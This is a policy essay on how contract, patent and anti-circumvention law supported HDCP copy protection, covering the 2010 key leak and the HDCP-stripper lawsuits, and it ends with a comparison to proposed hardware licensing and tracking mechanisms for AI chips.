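Under the statute, a measure counts as an access control if, in ordinary use, it requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. HDCP's keys seem to fit that description. The measure does not have to be hard to break, which helped HDCP because cryptographers had published its main weakness in 2001.

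A television company that did not want to sign DCP's licence in 2005 could lawfully leave out HDCP. It could also try to extract keys from other companies' televisions and build a set that decrypted films without a licence, but section 1201 made this very risky. The section's bans also cover any "component, or part thereof", so a court could look at the decryption circuit on its own, even if the company argued that people buy televisions to watch them, not to circumvent anything. Marks and Turnbull similarly argue that adding a clock to a box that illegally decrypts films should not make the box legal.

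They also explain why banning the act of circumvention would not have been enough. People circumvent protection in private, and systematically monitoring their homes would be neither feasible nor desirable. But most people will not take the time to break a system themselves, so the law can have a large effect by stopping companies from selling them the means to do it.

Section 1201 has exceptions, including some for encryption research and for making computer programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people who need to get around access controls for lawful uses of particular kinds of works. The Librarian's exemptions are no defence to the bans on supplying tools, so a viewer may be allowed to bypass a measure even if no company is allowed to sell the viewer a device that does it.

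The European Union's 2001 copyright directive similarly requires member states to prohibit both circumvention and the trade in circumvention devices. Under its preamble, manufacturers have no duty to design products to work with a particular protection measure. The directive and the DMCA both implement two 1996 international treaties, which require "adequate legal protection" against circumvention but do not specify whether this must extend to devices.

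### Why Congress could leave HDCP optional

Section 1201(c)(3), known as the "no mandate" clause, provides that section 1201 does not require a consumer electronics, telecommunications or computing product to respond to any particular technological measure, as long as the product does not fall under the bans on supplying circumvention tools.

The clause settled a dispute between manufacturers and content owners. Manufacturers did not want to be responsible for detecting every protection system a content owner might choose, including ones they had never heard of, but content owners objected to products designed to ignore protection.

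Letting manufacturers ignore encryption is much less dangerous than letting them ignore a copying flag, a marker in the video that means "do not copy". A recorder that ignores the flag can copy the film, but one that ignores HDCP receives only scrambled data. As Marks and Turnbull put it, nobody can decrypt content "by accident". Congress could therefore let manufacturers omit HDCP without exposing the films it protected.

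Macrovision's signal on videocassettes worked more like a copying flag, since recorders could ignore it, and section 1201(k) did require recorders to respond to it. Starting eighteen months after the DMCA became law, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder in the US unless it responded to automatic gain control, the main part of Macrovision's system. Beta recorders had to comply only once annual sales reached 1,000, and certain 8-millimetre machines only once they reached 20,000. Professional and second-hand recorders were exempt.

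Congress also limited how the studios could use this power. They could use the signals to stop people copying pay-per-view programmes and prerecorded tapes. They could also block a second copy of a programme from a subscription channel, but not the first. Viewers could still record ordinary broadcasts. DCP's licence, by contrast, does not limit which programmes a content owner may protect with HDCP.

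A mandate can still leave out important devices. In 1989 record companies and electronics manufacturers agreed on a system that allowed digital copies of an original recording but not copies of those copies. The US later required consumer electronics to respond to it. But according to Marks and Turnbull, neither the agreement nor the law covered personal computers, which went on to play and record digital music without following the system.

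### The Hollings bill and the cable label

In March 2002, Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have gone much further than section 1201(k). It would have required copy protection in digital media devices generally, including ordinary computers. Manufacturers, content owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on security standards for the FCC to make binding. If they had failed, the FCC would have set the standards itself. Computer companies opposed the bill, as they had opposed the studios' proposal in 1996, and it never came to a vote.

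A narrower rule succeeded the following year. Cable companies and television manufacturers wanted to sell digital televisions that could connect directly to a cable network, with a security card from the cable company instead of a set-top box. In December 2002, eight cable companies and 14 manufacturers, including Sony, Samsung and Panasonic, submitted an agreement to the FCC and asked it to turn parts of it into regulations. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2003), usually called the "plug and play" order, adopted most of what they had proposed.

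Under the order, a manufacturer could call a television "digital cable ready" only if the set met certain technical conditions. One was that it have a DVI or HDMI connector, which the final rules required to have HDCP. Sets of the lower 480p grade could have an analogue component connection instead. The requirement started on July 1, 2004 with half of a manufacturer's models of 36 inches or more, and was due to reach all high-definition models of 13 to 24 inches on July 1, 2007.

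TV Technology's *Digital plug-and-play rules broad reach to be felt in many areas* reported that labelled sets would need HDCP. But a manufacturer could sell a television without HDCP if it did not use the label or similar wording. The FCC acknowledged using the label as a "convenient procedural mechanism" to introduce a set of connectors. The rule was therefore somewhere between a supporting law and a mandate.

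The order was stricter with cable companies, which could not avoid the connector requirement by declining to use a label. From July 1, 2005, every new high-definition set-top box they acquired for subscribers had to have a DVI or HDMI connector, as well as a separate connector for recorders. This part of the order specifies the connectors but does not mention HDCP.

The chip maker Genesis Microchip objected to the use of HDCP and the two connectors. It argued that nobody had fully checked them for outstanding patent claims, and it questioned whether manufacturers could rely on fair licences and stable fees. The FCC replied that the technologies were already widely available and that their licences were "freely offered on non-discriminatory terms", and it offered to consider complaints if that changed. This gave DCP's private licence official support but left DCP to set the terms and prices.

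It did demand something in return from the companies that distributed films. The order stopped cable and satellite services from switching off a particular output for a particular programme, a technique called selectable output control. The FCC was concerned about people who had bought early high-definition televisions with only analogue inputs, since they could have lost the picture completely. The order also set the strictest copy protection that a service could apply:

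| Type of programme | Strictest limit on copying |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted broadcasts | None |
| Ordinary pay television | One generation of copies |
| Pay-per-view and video on demand | No copies, but viewers could pause for up to 90 minutes |

These limits closely followed those in section 1201(k). They also gave viewers a protection that DCP's own licence does not contain.

The order also required stricter product testing than DCP's licence did. A manufacturer had to submit its first model to the cable industry's laboratory or another qualified test centre, but could certify later models itself. The tests covered the security card and the cable connection, and checked that the television would not interfere with content protection.

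### How the order fell

The FCC's official notice, *Commercial Availability of Navigation Devices* (2003), made most of the rules effective on December 29, 2003. The labelling section could not take effect until the government's budget office approved its paperwork. The satellite company EchoStar, later called DISH, challenged the order in court because it had to obey the limits on copy protection but had taken no part in the negotiations between cable companies and manufacturers.

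On January 15, 2013, more than nine years after the FCC adopted the order, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *EchoStar Satellite L.L.C. v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had no authority to impose those limits on satellite services. One statute required the FCC to make sure that people could buy set-top boxes and similar equipment from independent companies. The FCC argued that the limits were an essential part of an agreement that would bring such equipment into shops. But satellite equipment was already in shops, and the judges did not accept that the FCC could impose any rule merely because an industry agreement contained it. They suggested that, by that logic, cable companies could have demanded a cap on their satellite rivals' high-definition channels.

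The other statute addressed encryption, but only on cable systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the FCC might therefore still have the power to apply some of the rules to cable companies alone, a question the court left open.

The court cancelled the HDCP requirement along with the rest of the order, because the FCC had insisted that the order could not work without its limits on copy protection. The majority opinion does not mention HDCP, and EchoStar had not complained about it. A 2005 court decision had already struck down the FCC's separate "broadcast flag" rules, under which the FCC had approved HDCP in 2004.

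The judgment removed restrictions on content distributors as well as duties on manufacturers. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, warned that cable companies were now free to disable analogue outputs, which for most users meant every connection except HDMI. The FCC had already granted the film industry an exception in 2010. Cancelling the order may therefore have increased the pressure to use HDCP, even though it ended the only federal rule requiring HDCP on labelled televisions.

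### Contracts, patents and secrets

Even without a mandate, several kinds of law help DCP keep unlicensed products off the market. They apply to different people and have different gaps.

| Kind of law | Whom it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Companies that signed the licence | Companies that never signed |
| Patent | Anyone who makes or sells a product that uses a patented invention | Patents expire and apply only in the countries that grant them |
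| Trade secret | People who take or disclose keys improperly | Protection usually ends once a secret is public, and generally allows honest reverse engineering |
| Anti-circumvention | Suppliers of devices that defeat HDCP | Companies that simply leave HDCP out |

A chip company that has not signed DCP's contract is not bound by its ban on cryptographic analysis. It could buy 40 televisions in a shop, extract their keys and work out DCP's master secret. If it bought the televisions honestly, it may not have broken trade-secret law either. Intel could sue it for infringing HDCP patents, but only where those patents are in force. US patents normally last 20 years from the application, so any on the original design of 2000 have probably expired. Section 1201 fills much of this gap, because it can apply to the company's products without a contract or a patent.

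Section 1201 can stop a company from selling a box that strips HDCP, but it does not require a licensed television company to solder its chips in place or protect its debug ports. Those duties come from DCP's robustness rules, which a court can enforce only because the company signed a contract.

### Technology, licences and law as one plan

The people who designed systems like HDCP did not expect licences to work on their own. Marks and Turnbull describe a strategy that combines technology, licences and law. They wrote about CSS and DTCP, shortly before HDCP's first specification, but HDCP followed the same approach.

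They did not think technology could keep out determined attackers, particularly since manufacturers could afford only limited security in a consumer product. The technology's purpose was "to keep honest people honest". Encryption also gave manufacturers a reason to take a licence, and the law was supposed to deal with companies that wanted access to the film without a licence.

Participation was meant to be voluntary for both manufacturers and studios. A company could build products without the protection system, but those products could not circumvent or interfere with it. The no-mandate clause and the bans on circumvention devices put almost exactly this principle into law.

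Without the bans, Marks and Turnbull argued, honest manufacturers would be at a disadvantage. A rival could break the encryption, sell a player without the licence's restrictions and attract customers who wanted to make copies. Other companies would then have little reason to sign the licence, and the "entire copy protection structure" would collapse. They said other countries should act quickly, citing a DVD hack recently published on a Norwegian website when Norway had no anti-circumvention law.

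The argument is persuasive about features but less so about fees. DCP's fees are too low for a large television company to risk a legal dispute to avoid them. The company would be much more tempted to sell a television or recorder that could copy any film.

### Did everyone affected agree to the rules?

Scholars have criticised this combination of licences and law because it lets private companies decide questions that copyright law used to settle in public. In *Wired Shut*, Gillespie argues that copy protection requires technology, law and commercial agreements to work together, and that this moves decisions about how people may use films and music into the design of their devices. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold has described how technology licences, consumer contracts and anti-circumvention law reinforce one another and can give rights holders more control than copyright alone.

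Section 1201(c)(1) preserves fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, as a defence to copyright infringement. But DCP's licence forbids televisions from copying any HDCP-protected film, even when the copying would be fair use. A teacher who wants to copy a short clip for a class may have a good defence under copyright law, but no licensed television can record it.

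Seltzer also objects that robustness rules conflict with open-source development, in which anyone can inspect and modify the software. A small developer might accept every limit on copying and still be unable to comply.

Defenders of licensing reply that manufacturers agreed to the rules. DCP offered them all the same published terms, and Marks and Turnbull describe a technical group in which 125 to 150 people met each month to discuss copy protection, and where anyone could attend and give a presentation. Marks and Turnbull also thought that fears about fair use might be alarmist, since studios need large audiences and would probably leave some formats unprotected. A uniform licence is arguably better for a small manufacturer than separate negotiations with every studio.

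This reply is fairly strong for the companies that signed, although the studios' control of popular films left those companies with an uncomfortable choice. It is much weaker for viewers and independent developers, who never signed anything. The plug and play order shows that a public process could protect viewers. The FCC invited comments, consumer groups supported restrictions on switching off outputs, and the final rules protected owners of older televisions and people who recorded programmes at home. DCP had no contractual reason to offer either group those protections.

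### What would have survived without these laws?

HDCP's main markets all had copyright law and enforceable contracts, and most soon had laws against circumvention. No market therefore shows how HDCP would have fared without this legal support, so any answer about how much it depended on the law is a judgement.

Without the plug and play order, HDCP would probably have spread almost as far. Dozens of manufacturers had signed licences by the summer of 2004, when the first deadline for labelled televisions passed. Europe's "HD ready" label required HDCP even though no regulator had ordered it, and DCP still had hundreds of licensees almost three years after the court cancelled the US order. The order may have brought HDCP sooner to small, cheap American televisions, whose buyers cared less about high-definition films.

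Section 1201 and its foreign equivalents probably mattered more. Without them, large television companies would still have had good reasons to sign, but shops could have openly sold converters that removed HDCP and recorders that accepted protected films. Licensed manufacturers would then have pressed DCP to relax its rules on copying, or looked for ways around them. HDCP would probably have remained in most televisions, but DCP would have had less control over what those televisions could do. Marks and Turnbull predicted a collapse, which seems more likely for the compliance rules than for the encryption.

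HDCP needed contract law to work as a form of regulation. If DCP could not have enforced its licence, it could still have refused to sell keys to a company that broke the rules, but a company that already had millions of keys could have ignored the rules until it needed more. Copyright mattered most, because it allowed the studios to withhold their films from services and disc formats that rejected protection. Without copyright, manufacturers would have had little reason to include HDCP.

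## What happened when keys leaked and rules were broken?

In September 2010 someone published the secret that DCP uses to make keys for HDCP 1.x. Any manufacturer could then make working keys for free, but manufacturers kept buying them from DCP, which still offers 1.x licences and key sets on its website.

### The master key appears online

On Monday, September 13, an unknown person posted an array of numbers that looked like the HDCP 1.x master key. The array is only about 11 kilobytes, so it fits easily on a web page.

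Intel confirmed on September 16 that the key was real. In Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms*, its spokesman Tom Waldrop said the company had derived device keys from the published numbers and found that they worked with genuine device keys.

Silicon UK's headline, *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, overstated what Intel had said. Waldrop said only that Intel was investigating how someone had obtained or worked out the key. Someone could have worked out the key without stealing anything from DCP, because cryptographers had shown in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices were enough to reconstruct it. Many people who followed copy protection closely still did not know about this weakness. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* describes a commenter, who had written a book on the subject, insisting that week that there was no master key and that Hollywood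 would never have accepted a system with one.

Waldrop gave two reasons why Intel did not expect much to change. Anyone who wanted to use the key would have to design a chip and build it into a device, which would take a lot of work and money. If someone did sell such a device, Intel and others could sue. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that Waldrop expected the HDCP ecosystem to carry on as before.

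The first reason had some force in 2010. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, passed on a comparison with DVDs, whose encryption anyone could break with a downloadable program. Breaking HDCP seemed to require custom hardware, so the studios had more to fear from black-market manufacturers than from hackers. One of Schneier's readers objected that it did not need special hardware, only more processing power than most people had. On that view, the obstacle would shrink as computers improved.

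### Princeton's analysis

Ed Felten, then director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, published an analysis the same week calling HDCP a "dead letter" as far as security was concerned. The leak defeated both HDCP's encryption and its authentication, since anyone could now decrypt a film captured from the cable or make keys that passed the handshake.

But he expected the effect on consumers to be minor. He thought mainstream manufacturers would probably keep taking licences and using HDCP, although some might take "a few more liberties" to make things work for their customers. He saw HDCP as mainly a tool for shaping the electronics market, and the leak did not change that.

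Felten had already explained this view in 2006, in a post called "HDCP: Why So Weak?" on the Princeton CITP blog. At the time, no affordable equipment could record uncompressed high-definition video from a cable, and he expected the master key to be public by the time such equipment existed. Since HDCP would do little to prevent copying before or after the leak, Felten concluded that companies would pay for the extra circuitry because the encryption was "a hook on which to hang lawsuits" against makers of unlicensed displays and converters.

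An engineer who had worked on several security systems disagreed in the comments. In his experience, managers weakened security because they did not understand it and treated it like any other feature they could trim. Felten agreed this was possible, but thought managers who really cared about security would have listened to their engineers.

Another reader had made a related argument that spring in a comment on Princeton CITP's post about HDCP's design. The reader argued that because US law protects weak encryption as much as strong encryption, the studios gained more from getting a system into products quickly than from making it secure. The reader also predicted that the licence would keep restricting manufacturers long after someone broke HDCP. This largely happened, although it does not prove that the designers planned it.

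### What forged keys could not replace

The leak supplied only HDCP keys. A company building an unlicensed Blu-ray player would still need AACS keys, which came with their own licence, but a television needs no second set of keys. The leak was therefore most useful to makers of displays and of boxes that imitate displays.

Intel's patents on the original design probably had about a decade left in 2010. Trade-secret law could do little to protect the master key once it was published, but it still protected DCP's other confidential material, including the constant that every HDCP 2.x device contains.

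Anti-circumvention law was more important. A television or converter with forged keys decrypts films without permission, which is close to the main thing section 1201 bans. The case against a player with forged keys is less clear, because the player encrypts the film on its way to the screen. One of Felten's readers suggested in 2010 that this might not count as circumvention. The argument is plausible, but a company that relied on it would still need to get AACS keys.

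DCP could also have online listings for unlicensed products removed. The Joint Creators and Copyright Owners, a group of trade associations for films, games, music and books, cited these takedowns when defending HDCP in 2018. A takedown request costs far less than a lawsuit, and it can work even when the manufacturer is in a country where DCP would struggle to enforce a judgment. Dark Reading wrote in 2010 that Americans probably could not buy unlicensed devices lawfully, but that the situation was different in countries with weaker enforcement, such as China.

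Forging keys made no commercial sense for an ordinary television company. A company making a million sets would have saved about $30,000 a year in fees, but risked lawsuits, the loss of its retailers and, in the US, statutory damages of up to $2,500 for each device.

No licence, at any price, would have allowed a company to sell a box for removing HDCP. The leak therefore mainly helped companies that could not have complied anyway.

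### The case against LegendSky

The best-documented lawsuits concern "strippers", boxes that sit between a player and a screen and remove the encryption. On December 31, 2015, Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the Chinese company behind the HDFury brand, in a federal court in New York.

Their complaint named 14 products but accused only one, the HDFury Integral, of defeating HDCP 2.2, the version that protects 4K films. The plaintiffs had tested the Integral and two older devices, and alleged that all three decrypted protected video and sent it on unencrypted. They also quoted LegendSky's own website, which described a black box that removes HDCP for use with an incompatible monitor as illegal "to the letter of the law".

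LegendSky claimed on its website that it and its parent had both applied for HDCP membership, that LegendSky had received membership immediately after paying the annual fee, and that a test centre had found its design compliant. DCP denied that LegendSky had a licence to sell the devices and added a claim for false advertising. The plaintiffs asked the court for money, an injunction, the destruction of LegendSky's stock, and an order making LegendSky name every supplier of the devices and their components.

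The suppliers mattered because the 2010 leak cannot explain how a box passes the HDCP 2.2 handshake. The key that DCP uses to sign 2.x certificates is not known to have leaked, and DCP had fixed the flaws that researchers found in earlier 2.x versions. The simplest explanation is that the Integral contained a genuine chip from a licensed manufacturer, although the complaint does not allege this.

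If that is right, DCP's power to revoke cloned or leaked keys would have been little help against a box with its own genuine, secret key. DCP would have had to rely on the courts and the shops instead.

LegendSky answered in March 2016, according to TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims*. It said its devices converted newer versions of HDCP to older ones, such as 1.4, so that equipment could work together, and did not strip HDCP. It argued that the DMCA and DCP's licence allowed this. It named Netflix, Disney, NBC and CBS as customers that had bought its devices for legitimate purposes.

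LegendSky also counterclaimed, accusing DCP of using the lawsuit to protect a monopoly and the licence fees that came with it, and of defaming LegendSky by portraying it as a criminal enterprise.

LegendSky's conversion argument had some basis, because DCP's specification lets an HDCP 2.2 repeater pass some content to 1.x devices, though not content that the source has marked as Type 1. But LegendSky's account contradicted the plaintiffs' test results. Conversion also does harm, because a 4K film moved from 2.2 to 1.4 is left with encryption that no longer stops a determined copier.

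The two sides dropped all their claims in 2016 under a private settlement, so no judge decided the question. TechRaptor reported that LegendSky then emailed customers to say that several products were no longer available because of the settlement. These were digital-to-analogue converters, which DCP had told the court were illegal under previous rulings. The devices that had prompted the lawsuit stayed on sale, and TechRaptor called this an apparent defeat for DCP and Warner Bros.

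That seems a fair description of the market. DCP removed some older products but not the one it had presented as the greatest threat. But the settlement is not a legal precedent for LegendSky's argument, because either side may have had other reasons to settle.

### The case against Ace Deal

DCP and Warner Bros. did much better against Ace Deal, a hardware seller in California. TorrentFreak's *4K Content Protection “Stripper” Must Pay $5 Million in Damages* cites court papers in which the company, which had sold 2,078 devices, admitted breaking the DMCA and agreed to pay $5,250,000. Ace Deal also accepted a permanent injunction against selling similar products, and had already taken the devices off its website.

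The payment is about $2,526 per device, just above the statutory maximum of $2,500, so it probably reflects the number of boxes sold rather than any estimate of films copied or sales lost. TorrentFreak doubted that such a small company would ever pay in full. A large, publicised settlement could still deter other shops from stocking HDCP strippers, without DCP having to sue them.

Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* attributes the different outcomes to LegendSky's conversion defence, which Ace Deal did not have. Geography may also have mattered, because an American court can easily reach the assets of a seller in California, while a manufacturer in China can keep producing even if it loses some American customers.

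Neither defendant was a mainstream television company that had quietly broken its licence. DCP may have settled such disputes privately, so the lack of published cases does not show that its licensees always complied.

### Did manufacturers keep signing?

HDCP did well at keeping manufacturers inside the licence, which is one measure of its success. When the key leaked, Waldrop told TechPowerUp that the technology would remain effective and pointed to the large number of licensed devices and several hundred licensees. There were later over 550 licensees in 2015 and more than 500 in 2018. These totals are too rough to show a slight rise or fall, but they rule out a mass departure.

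Digital Content Protection's *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase* (2023) announced that DCP would charge adopters more for device keys from March 15, 2024. DCP sent a similar notice about 1.x keys on the same day. Since the leak thirteen years earlier, adopters could have calculated the 1.x keys themselves, so they were paying for permission to use them.

The leak did not drive manufacturers away from HDMI, the connector that most often carries HDCP. Digital TV News' *Adopted by 750+ Manufacturers, HDMI is a Must-Have for Consumer Electronics* forecast that manufacturers would ship 229 million HDMI devices in 2008. By 2017, according to its *Shipments of HDMI products near 900 million units in 2017*, almost 1,800 companies had adopted HDMI and annual shipments were about four times as high. These figures are only a rough guide to the growth of the HDCP market, because a company can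 license HDMI without HDCP.

It is harder to tell whether manufacturers also kept to the rules. DCP does not publish how many breaches it finds, and it has few ways under its licence to inspect a finished product. Manufacturers could have taken small liberties, as Felten predicted, without the public finding out.

### Did HDCP stop copying?

The record on the other measure, preventing unauthorised copies, is much worse. In November 2015, pirated 4K copies of Netflix and Amazon videos began to circulate. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sue 4k Content Protection “Stripper”* called these leaks unusual because the services had protected their 4K streams well until then.

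LegendSky had shipped its first new boxes from China early that month, a few days before the copies appeared. A buyer confirmed to TorrentFreak that the device worked. The timing suggests a link, and Engadget's *Intel, Warner sue over device that strips 4K copy protection* (2016) also noted it, but nobody has established how the copies were made. DCP and Warner Bros. did not blame an HDFury device for any particular leak in their complaint.

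The copiers may have avoided HDCP by breaking the streaming services' own encryption, which would have given them a smaller file and a better copy. When Digital Content Protection defended HDCP before the US Copyright Office in 2018, it stressed that copying a film from the cable is inefficient. A Blu-ray film takes up tens of gigabytes on the disc but terabytes once the player has decompressed it. Two hours of ordinary high-definition video, at 24 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, take up about 1.1 terabytes, and a 4K film takes up four times as much. The copier then has to compress the film again, which can reduce its quality.

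It is hard to judge HDCP by the amount of piracy. If copiers usually have easier ways to copy, neither breaking HDCP nor perfecting it would greatly change the number of illegal copies. No known figures separate copies made through HDCP connections from those made in other ways.

In 2015 the plaintiffs, DCP and Warner Bros., warned that a compromise of HDCP 2.2 would discourage studios from releasing ultra-high-definition films and manufacturers from building the screens. LegendSky's devices stayed on sale, yet in January 2018 the president of HDMI's licensing body described 4K televisions and content as widely available. Either the devices did less damage than the plaintiffs feared, or studios had enough to gain from 4K to accept the damage.

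### What HDCP cost lawful users

Felten thought HDCP's main practical effect was to add one more way for electronics to fail to work with a television. A reader of his 2010 post complained of waiting 30 seconds for the handshake every time a computer monitor woke up. Others blamed HDCP for delays when switching between devices, though one pointed out that HDMI equipment also has to adjust to different signal speeds. These are anecdotes, and there seems to be no reliable count of failed handshakes.

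New versions also made working equipment obsolete. Someone who bought a 4K player and a 4K television with HDCP 2.2 might still have had to replace the audio-video receiver between them, because a receiver with an older version of HDCP cannot pass on a film marked as Type 1. Techdirt's *Warner Brothers, Intel Begin Futile Legal Assault To Defend Ultra HD* (2016) argued that HDCP 2.2 mostly pushed consumers into buying home-theatre components they might not need. If LegendSky's list of customers was accurate, even film and television companies were buying converters to make their own equipment work together.

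The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang wanted to make a recorder called the NeTVCR, which would decrypt HDCP so that people could save a programme, move it to another device or convert it to another format. Huang (2017) asked the Copyright Office for permission to circumvent HDCP for any lawful purpose. He said HDCP prevented uses such as showing two films side by side for a class, putting a live commentary next to a political debate, or displaying a warning over a film when someone opens the front door.

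DCP replied that HDCP encrypts whatever the source sends, regardless of content. A player or television can combine pictures or add text if its manufacturer builds in that function, and the licence allows the temporary storage this requires. DCP attached manuals for televisions that could show one picture inside another. It also pointed to recorders from TiVo and the cable companies, and to game consoles that let players record their games.

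This answers much of Huang's list, but DCP's own exhibits show some of the limits. According to the Sony manual, a viewer could combine an HDMI picture with a broadcast or an analogue input, but not with a second HDMI picture, so a teacher could not use that set to compare films from two HDMI players. HDCP's rules did not require this limit, but the teacher's only lawful way around it was to find a different licensed product.

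DCP's claim that HDCP adds no restrictions of its own is harder to accept. Its licence forbids a receiver to copy any protected film, even one that the source's own system would allow the viewer to copy. DCP proposed that Huang license both HDCP and the systems that protect films at the source, and build a recorder that copies only what those systems permit. ESA, the video-game publishers' association, likewise told him to get a licence and build his product. That advice is reasonable for someone who wants to put text over a picture, but it does not help someone who wants to record from the HDMI cable, because the licence prohibits such recording.

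The studios and their allies argued that the restriction benefits consumers. In 2018 people could rent a new film online for $5.99 and an older one for as little as $2.99. The Joint Creators and Copyright Owners warned that if people could save a permanent copy from the cable, they would rent instead of buying, and studios would have less reason to offer cheap rentals. DVD CCA and AACS LA, which license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, added that breaking HDCP would also defeat the protection on the disc, since the same film passes through the cable.

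The best defence of HDCP after the leak is the studios' argument that online rentals depend on it. Encryption that experts can break may still stop most customers, who will not search for an unlicensed box to save a few dollars. But online rentals survived the publication of the master key and the sale of devices that strip HDCP, so they may depend on it less than the studios claimed.

infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office* (2018) reports that the Librarian of Congress declined the exemption Huang requested for lack of legal and factual support. Because the decision was based on how little evidence Huang had provided, it does not establish that HDCP does lawful users no harm. Even with the exemption, section 1201 would still have stopped him from selling the NeTVCR.

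Huang was already challenging section 1201 in a lawsuit filed in July 2016. The studios and other copyright owners supported the government in a 2019 brief, Motion Picture Association's *Green v. Department of Justice*. They argued that the DMCA would be less effective without its bans, and that distributing Huang's tools would cause the harms Congress had meant to prevent.

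## What could a licence for AI chips be attached to?

Television companies sign DCP's licence to get the keys that players require. A licence for AI accelerators would also need to be attached to something that chip makers want and can get only by accepting the rules. It might be the models that AI companies keep secret, the factories and memory that chip makers depend on, the software and connectors that link chips together, or the conditions that large customers and lenders set.

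### What the licence might require

Most proposals rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in an AI chip that let others verify or limit its location or use. A licence could require attestation, location checks or authorisation that expires.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the state of its software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how this works on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA burns a secret signing key into each chip during manufacture, and no software can read it. When a customer wants to check the chip, the chip signs a report on its condition. NVIDIA's verification service compares that report, along with measurements from the server's main processor, with the values expected from an unmodified system. If they match, the customer can send the system secrets such as the key that decrypts a model.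 HDCP's handshake does not include a report on a device's software.

Location checks use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Extra delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a chip can look closer only if someone has extracted its signing key and answers for it from another place. HDCP 2.x's locality check works on the same principle.

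The most intrusive function is authorisation that expires, usually called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that each unlock a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another key. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. A 30-day training run would then take more than eight years.

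### How the proposals developed

Two US think tanks published the best-known early proposals in 2024. RAND's report covered offline licensing and a "fixed set" design, in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a security module that would link a chip's operation to a licence key, like a software product key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) set out a version meant to be as simple as possible, using firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. A regulator could make smuggled chips useless by not issuing new licences.

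The main proposal of 2025, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), was more ambitious. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this processor as monitoring every instruction and data transfer. It could measure how much computation a company had used, check which data had gone into a model, or stop a training run at an agreed limit.

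*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the checks could change after installation as technology and policy developed. DCP's amendments, by contrast, do not apply to licensed televisions that manufacturers have already shipped. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that different parties could set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states.

FlexHEG is still a design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls its list of uses "rough sketches" and says that some may not be practical or desirable. Ansari rates flexHEG, on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing further research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

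Chip space may not be the main obstacle to an off switch. One design would scatter 10,000 small locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That makes 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per lock is tight, because protection against physical attacks would need more circuitry.

### What chips can do in late 2026

| Function | State in late 2026 |
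|---|---|
| Attestation and protected processing | Available on recent NVIDIA data-centre chips; Google has announced a chip with confidential inference but lists it as "coming soon" |
| Location checks | NVIDIA offers them through monitoring software |
| Counting computation | The H100 has counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Expiring authorisation | Still needs research, according to Ansari |

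Attestation is the most mature of these because cloud customers wanted it for their own security. It is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, even from the company that runs the server. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip to support confidential computing, in 2023. Blackwell servers can extend the protection across eight chips. In NVIDIA's tests with one large model, turning the protection on reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload.

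Eight chips are enough to run many models, but the largest training runs use thousands. The H100's security features also do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, according to a RAND finding that Ansari quotes. NVIDIA designed them for clouds where several customers share a machine, not for a government that can open the server in its own building.

Other chip makers are behind NVIDIA. Jang found in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, using public documentation, that only NVIDIA's accelerators had this protection on the chip itself. AMD's accelerators depended on the server's main processor for it, and neither Google's TPUs nor Amazon's Trainium chips encrypted their memory in hardware. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now lists the TPU 8tx, which Google designed for secure and confidential inference (running finished models), but the chip is not yet on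 sale.

For location checks, NVIDIA has a service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers to report the condition of the chips. NVIDIA says the program is read-only and the service verifies each chip's integrity daily or on demand. This verification, called attestation, works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

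Technical difficulty is probably not what holds location checks back. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview with Bill Foster, a US congressman who supports a bill to require location checks. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do this, but had never put it in writing. Eight months earlier, the chip industry's trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

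A licence written today could require attestation and some form of location check on new chips, but not yet offline licensing on the same terms.

### Closed model weights as the new films

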